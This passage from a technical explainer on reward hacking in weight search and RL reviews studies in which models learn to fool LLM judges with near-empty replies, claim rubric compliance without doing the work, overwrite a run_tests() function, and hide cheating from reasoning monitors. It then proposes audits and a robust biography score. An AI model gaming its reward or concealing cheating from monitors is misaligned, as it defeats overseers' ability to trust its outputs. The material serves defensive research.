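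4. Change the prompts. The gain should survive new wording and a different answer format. If it disappears when the prompt asks for the answer in a plain sentence, the search probably taught the model to write "####".

5. Restore the original weights one part at a time, then do the reverse by adding each part of the change to the original model.

The two halves of the last test can give different results. Suppose restoring layer 12 to its original weights lowers accuracy from 70% to 55%, but changing only layer 12 in the original model raises it from 50% to 52%. The change in layer 12 is necessary for most of the gain, but it has little effect without the changes to other layers. Restoring weights can also show that most of a change is irrelevant to the trained task, as Ba and colleagues found with ES.

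If the change passes all five tests, the designer can say that it improves reasoning on this kind of problem and identify which parts of the change are needed. This doesn't show that the model's reasoning is stored in those parts, because a different change elsewhere might have the same effect, as happened with the two repairs to Qwen3.5-0.8B.

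## How can reward hacking be predicted, detected and limited?

The controls in the last section test a change to the weights after a search has produced it. Before the search, a designer can test the scorer itself by giving it deliberately bad replies and counting how many it accepts. Many LLM judges accept replies that are almost empty.

### What judges accept

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a case of reward hacking discovered when an RL run collapsed. The model had stopped solving problems and was replying only with phrases such as "Solution" or "Thought process:". The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, kept marking these replies correct even though it had the correct answers to compare them with.

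They then gave ten such replies to a range of judges. These are the false-positive rates for three of the replies on a mixed set of factual and common-sense questions:

| Reply | Llama 3 70B | Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4o | o1 | Claude 4 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single colon | 77.2% | 49.2% | 15.7% | 4.7% | 0.4% | 1.0% |
| "Thought process:" | 73.0% | 67.0% | 11.7% | 28.9% | 3.4% | 0.5% |
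| "Let's solve this problem step by step." | 59.8% | 70.5% | 15.4% | 23.8% | 2.2% | 4.1% |

The larger Qwen judge did much worse than the smaller one. Asking a judge to reason first, or taking a majority vote, didn't reliably help. Leaving the question out of the judge's prompt helped a lot, because the judge then only had to compare the reply with the correct answer.

Zhao and colleagues also trained a more robust judge. They cut 20,000 model-written solutions to their first sentence, labelled them wrong, and added them to 160,000 ordinary examples. The new judge accepted almost none of the ten replies, even though the added examples included none of them. It still agreed closely with human markers on ordinary answers.

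More recent judges can still have one major weakness. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) tested the 2026 model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B as a judge on 14 kinds of empty reply to mathematics problems. The model accepted a lone "{" on 85% of the problems and almost never accepted the other 13 kinds.

A longer reply can exploit a judge by describing a good answer instead of giving one. In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) used an LLM judge with rubrics to train models on science questions. Asked for a derivation in statistical physics, one model replied that its answer first presents the count, then derives the distribution, is at least 7,000 words long, and meets the rubric criteria. The judge gave this reply full marks, but gave 0.648 to a reply in which another model wrote out actual formulas.

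After the first model had been through 600 steps of RL, a keyword search flagged 75.2% of its replies for claims of this kind. Wang and colleagues had the same judge regrade the flagged replies with an instruction not to give credit for claims alone, and the model's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404. So the judge could recognise unsupported claims, but its original instructions didn't tell it to discount them.

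The habit probably came from the training before RL. The first model had learned to copy replies by a teacher model that could see the rubric and was told to maximise its score. The second model had written its own replies and learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next token. Only 1.7% of the second model's replies were flagged, and regrading lowered its score by 0.005. The same judge scored both models in RL, so the judge's weakness alone doesn't explain which model exploited it.

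### Which loophole does a model find first?

Lyu and colleagues made this idea into a forecast. RL can reinforce an exploit only if the model writes it and the judge accepts it. For each kind of exploit they define:

exposure = N × p × FPR

N is the number of replies per training step, p is the share of the starting model's replies that use the exploit, and FPR is the judge's false-positive rate on those replies. Exposure is therefore the expected number of rewarded exploits per step at the start of training.

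In one run, 2.13% of the starting model's replies only asserted that its "advanced algorithms" had found the answer to be correct. The judge accepted this on 61% of problems. With 256 replies per step, the exposure was 256 × 0.0213 × 0.61, or 3.33 accepted replies per step. A second exploit said that the answer was correct and could be proven from theorems, without naming an answer. The judge accepted it 90% of the time, but it made up only 0.59% of replies, so its exposure was about 1.4. As forecast, the first exploit took off first, at step 60.

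The starting model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, wrote such replies only 19 times in 174,760. Before RL, Lyu and colleagues therefore fine-tuned it on 2,000 of its own correct answers, with some replaced by exploits. Each of the 14 exploits made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples. These shares rotated across three versions of the model, so each exploit's frequency changed while the judge's false-positive rate for it stayed the same.

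They then ran GRPO 36 times for 300 steps each, with seven judges. They used each of four judges to train all three versions on hard problems and on easy ones (24 runs), and each of the other three to train them on hard problems only (9 runs). Three control runs used models without planted exploits. The judge's verdict was the only reward, and a separate program checked the answers without affecting training. An exploit counted as established when the share of test replies that used it, were wrong and fooled the judge rose by at least five percentage points at two checks in a row.

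This happened in 12 runs, and in all of them the first exploit to become established was the one with the highest exposure. It also had the highest false-positive rate in six runs and the highest frequency in the starting model in two, but in five it ranked first on neither factor. A judge's ordinary accuracy was a poor predictor of whether it would be exploited. One judge with 97.9% accuracy was exploited in all three of its runs on hard problems, while a related judge with 93.3% accuracy was exploited in only one.

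Exposure also roughly predicted when an exploit would take off. In the main runs, an exploit with exposure x took off at about step 281/x^1.03. For an exposure of 3.33, this gives step 82, with a 90% range of 44 to 153.

Lyu and colleagues planted only two exploits in each of six further runs, including the 3.33 case. Together, the two exploits made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. The researchers chose pairs for which exposure disagreed with one of its two factors, and recorded each forecast before training. Exposure predicted the correct exploit in all six runs, and each took off within the predicted range, though earlier than the central estimate.

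### Hard problems and later takeovers

All 12 exploited runs used hard problems, which the starting model solved once or twice in eight attempts. None of the 12 runs on easy problems was exploited, even with exposure as high as 9.4.

The reason Lyu and colleagues give is the way GRPO compares replies. It scores each reply against seven others to the same problem. If the judge accepts a share q of the eight, an accepted reply gets an advantage of √(7(1 − q)/(8q)). On hard problems the judges accepted about 20% of replies, for an advantage of 1.9. On easy ones they accepted about 64%, for an advantage of 0.7. The same accepted exploit therefore moved the weights far more on a hard problem, where it was often the only reply in its group to earn anything. (The hard and easy sets also came from different mixes of sources, so difficulty may not be the whole explanation.)

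Exposure predicts only which exploit comes first. In three of the six runs with two exploits, the second exploit had replaced the first by step 300, although its exposure had started at 1.46 or less. In the main runs, no exploit with an exposure that low came first. The judge accepted the second exploit more often, and once the first made up most of each group, that difference determined which one grew.

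Blocking an exploit delayed reward hacking only briefly. In two extra runs, Lyu and colleagues added a rule that rejected the previously dominant exploit. A different exploit became common instead, 10 steps later in one run and 20 steps later in the other.

These results come from one small model that solved mathematics problems with whole-number answers. The exploits were planted from a known list. A larger model might find an exploit that isn't on any list, and that exploit's exposure can't be calculated in advance. I trust the threshold and the timing formula less than the general point that a judge's flaw matters only as much as the model's tendency to hit it.

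### Would exposure work for altered weights?

Nobody seems to have tested the idea in a search over weights. The calculation would have to change, because ES compares whole models and usually decodes greedily.

Greedy decoding hides replies that a model gives only rarely, so the risk of reward hacking depends on how often a perturbation makes the exploit the most probable reply. A designer could estimate this frequency by making 100 perturbed copies of the model at the noise scale of the planned search, running them on the same prompts, and counting the exploits in their replies.

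The payoff would differ too. Suppose a perturbation replaces a share x of a model's ordinary replies with an exploit, and the judge used to accept a share a of the replies that it replaced. The model's score then changes by:

x × (FPR − a)

Suppose the judge accepts the exploit 69% of the time. On hard prompts, where it accepted 22% of ordinary replies, a perturbation that puts the exploit in a tenth of replies gains 4.7 percentage points. On easy prompts, where it accepted 64% of ordinary replies, the same perturbation gains only 0.5. Hard prompts would therefore probably make exploits more rewarding in ES too, even though ES has no groups of eight. Lyu and colleagues tried a refined version of exposure that includes this difference between the acceptance rates for exploits and ordinary replies, and it separated exploited from unexploited patterns slightly better than the plain version.

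One audit before the search would not be enough, because the weights will have changed after a few hundred rounds, and perturbing the new weights may produce exploits that no perturbed copy of the original model showed.

### What penalties do

The obvious response to a known exploit is to deduct points for it. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, tested this on Qwen3-4B with GRPO. The prompt in their coding task named the function that would evaluate the solution, run_tests(). The model could replace the real test by writing its own function with that name, and without a monitor it learned to do this in all ten runs.

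They then added a penalty and a monitor, such as an LLM judge or a probe (a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations). Most runs still learned to cheat. In runs with the judge, the cheating code looked different, and the share of it followed by an explanation rose from 5% to 29%. These explanations made the judge slightly more likely to miss the cheating.

Wong and colleagues simulated monitors by randomly flipping some of the true labels. At 70% and 90% accuracy, these simulated monitors did at least as well as real monitors that had been equally or more accurate before training. The model can't learn to exploit random errors, but it can learn to repeat a trick that fools a real monitor every time.

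Whether cheating scores higher than an honest attempt also depends on the size of the penalty and the difficulty of the problems. A passing solution received 3 points, code that runs received 0.5, and a flagged reply lost 3. With a monitor that is right 90% of the time, cheating scores 3.5 − 0.9 × 3, or 0.8 on average. An honest attempt that succeeds 35% of the time scores 0.35 × 3 + 0.5 − 0.1 × 3, or 1.25. Honest attempts score higher as long as the monitor is right more than about 83% of the time, or more than 90% if only 20% of honest attempts succeed.

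This fits their finding that only 60% of unmonitored runs learned to cheat when they replaced hard problems with easier ones. More capable judges also stayed more reliable during training, although a fixed test beforehand had shown little difference between judges. Lowering the threshold at which the monitor flags a reply helped too. With these changes, penalties from an LLM judge reduced cheating to about its original level in two other tasks, medical advice and biographies. The probe worked for medical advice but did little to reduce cheating in biographies.

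Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, studied penalties in simulations of 32 real regulations, from which they had removed the amendments that later closed loopholes. A model wrote plans to score well under the rules, a second model simulated the results, and RL rewarded the better plans. Nobody asked for loopholes, but the plans rediscovered 61% of those the amendments had closed. One plan for airline tickets was to book a flight with a layover at the real destination and get off there, which can be cheaper than a direct ticket.

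Liu and colleagues multiplied the points lost for bad outcomes, such as a suspended account, by up to 20. The first loophole took longer to appear, but the share of loopholes found by the end barely changed. These penalties apply only when a plan is caught, so a plan that exploits the rules undetected loses no points.

A KL penalty made little difference. On three of the regulations, the model found 70% of the loopholes without a penalty and between 67% and 73% with penalties of five different strengths. Sampling with less randomness had the largest effect, reducing the share found to 57%, but it did so by making the plans less varied.

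Patches had a similar weakness. After each round, the program wrote a new rule against every loophole that had worked and added it to the prompt. Over 100 rounds on five of the regulations, the model kept finding loopholes. Later plans often reused the old mechanism, reworded to comply with the new rule, because many of the rules banned a description of the exploit without removing its cause.

A penalty can also hide the behaviour it is meant to remove. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025), cited by Wong and colleagues, found that when training penalises cheating that a monitor finds in a model's written reasoning, the model can keep cheating but stop revealing it there. The same risk exists in weight search. If a fitness function deducts points when the reasoning mentions a shortcut, a perturbation that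 removes only the mention scores just as well as one that removes the shortcut.

### Evaluators outside the search

A hidden test set catches exploits that depend on particular questions. In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) asked seven AI agents to build the best predictive model they could from tables of data. Each task contained a shortcut that raised the score on a public test but not on a hidden one. The agents exploited it in 57% of runs, and telling them not to lowered the rate by only 6.2 percentage points. On the task scored by accuracy, the median gap between public and hidden scores was 25 points in runs that LLM judges labelled as hacking and half a point in the others. The judges could see the hidden scores, so the gap partly determined the label, but a gap that large is easy to notice.

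Testing on new questions doesn't help if the exploit works on every question. A judge that accepts "{" will accept it on the hidden set too, so the designer also needs a different judge. Even a different LLM judge is only a partial check. In three of the runs by Wong and colleagues, the judge used in training lost 43% of its accuracy by the end, and three other judges not used in training lost between 30% and 34% on the same replies. The model had learned tricks that fool LLM judges in general. Exposing them fully would have required a check that doesn't rely on an LLM judge, such as running the real tests or asking a person.

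### A fitness function for accurate biographies

The biography task of Wong and colleagues shows how a reasonable-looking score can fail. The score was the sum of correctness (the share of claims that Wikipedia supports), detail (the number of claims divided by 15, capped at 1) and quality as rated by an LLM judge. The flawed version counted detail twice. The last column of the table shows the sum of the three scores with equal weights.

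| Training | Detail | Correctness | Quality | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.47 | 1.00 |
| Equal weights | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 1.40 |
| Double weight on detail | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.39 | 1.46 |
| Double weight, with a simple judge penalty | 0.93 | 0.09 | 0.33 | 1.35 |
| Double weight, with an improved judge penalty | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.55 | 1.27 |

When the search gave detail double weight, the resulting model filled its biographies with invented dates, awards and institutions. This model also has the highest equal-weight score, so that score can reward the same invention. The runs that used equal weights didn't find such a model, but a longer or different search might.

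Suppose a designer wants to use ES for the same purpose. The first thing to write down is the target, in words that a person could check: a biography of at most 200 words that covers the main facts of someone's life and contains no false statements. The flaw in the score above is then easy to see, since a false claim earns as much for detail as a true one. An alternative is:

S = (min(F, 10) − 2U)/10

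F is the number of distinct claims about the person that the evidence supports, and U is the number it doesn't support. General statements count towards neither. Adding a claim raises the expected score only if the claim has more than a two-thirds chance of being accepted, and after ten supported claims, adding more can't raise the score.

The following table lists easy ways to score well and gives each one's score when the fact-checking works and when it fails completely.

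| Reply | Score if the checks work | Score if they fail |
|---|---|---|
| Honest biography: eight supported claims, one unsupported | 0.6 | – |
| Three supported claims and twelve invented ones | −2.1 | 1.0 |
| Eight general truths about politicians | 0 | 0.8 |
| One fact, restated eight ways | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| "I have no information about this person" | 0 | 0 |

Three of the low-effort replies would outscore the honest one if the checks failed, so these need auditing. The designer can write 200 examples of each, for instance by changing the dates and awards in real biographies, and run them through the scorer. Invented claims raise the score only if the checker accepts more than two thirds of them. Filler and repetition are harder to rule out because they lose no points when the scorer spots them, so even a small false-positive rate lets them raise the average score. The 200-word limit restricts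 how much of either a reply can contain.

The score can favour refusal even when every check works. Only 23% of Qwen3-4B's claims were supported at the start, so it would average well below zero, and a search could raise its score fastest by making it decline to answer. The batch therefore needs questions about people the model knows well, or a smaller initial deduction for unsupported claims.

The designer should also run altered copies of the starting model and count how often they give each reply that exploits a flaw in the scorer. A flaw that many copies exploit needs fixing before the search. One that no copy exploits can wait, but it should stay on the list for later checks.

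A second judge then monitors the search without influencing the scores. It should come from a different model family, use different evidence, and be required to quote the passage that supports each claim, as Wang and colleagues' final grader was. People should also check some biographies, because the second judge may share the first one's blind spots. Chen and colleagues give a cost of about $4 per long reply, so 100 biographies would cost around $400, which is affordable a few times per search but not every round.

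The stopping rule has to be fixed in advance, since a rising score makes it tempting to continue. Every 20 rounds, the designer could have the second judge assess 500 biographies of new people and record the share with no false statement and at least five main facts. If that share is at least five percentage points below its best value at two checks in a row, the search stops and returns to the weights from the best check. The sample has to be fairly large because chance alone can produce a five-point drop. If two sets of weights are equally good, pass half the time, and agree as closely as Cho and Han's pairs, the later one will look at least five points worse about 5% of the time with 200 biographies and 0.5% of the time with 500. The best result from many checks is also likely to be partly luck, so the final figure should come from biographies of people that neither judge has seen.

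Finally, someone has to read some of the biographies. Reading twenty of the highest-scoring ones, twenty chosen at random and the twenty on which the two judges disagree most would take an afternoon. In RandOpt or a breeding search, the sample should include replies from every surviving model, since each may have its own exploit. If the reader finds a new exploit, the designer should change what the score rewards, add the exploit to the audit list, and restart from weights that don't yet produce it. If the designer penalised the exploit and continued from the same model, that model would already write it often, and a slightly reworded version could have a high exposure from the first round.
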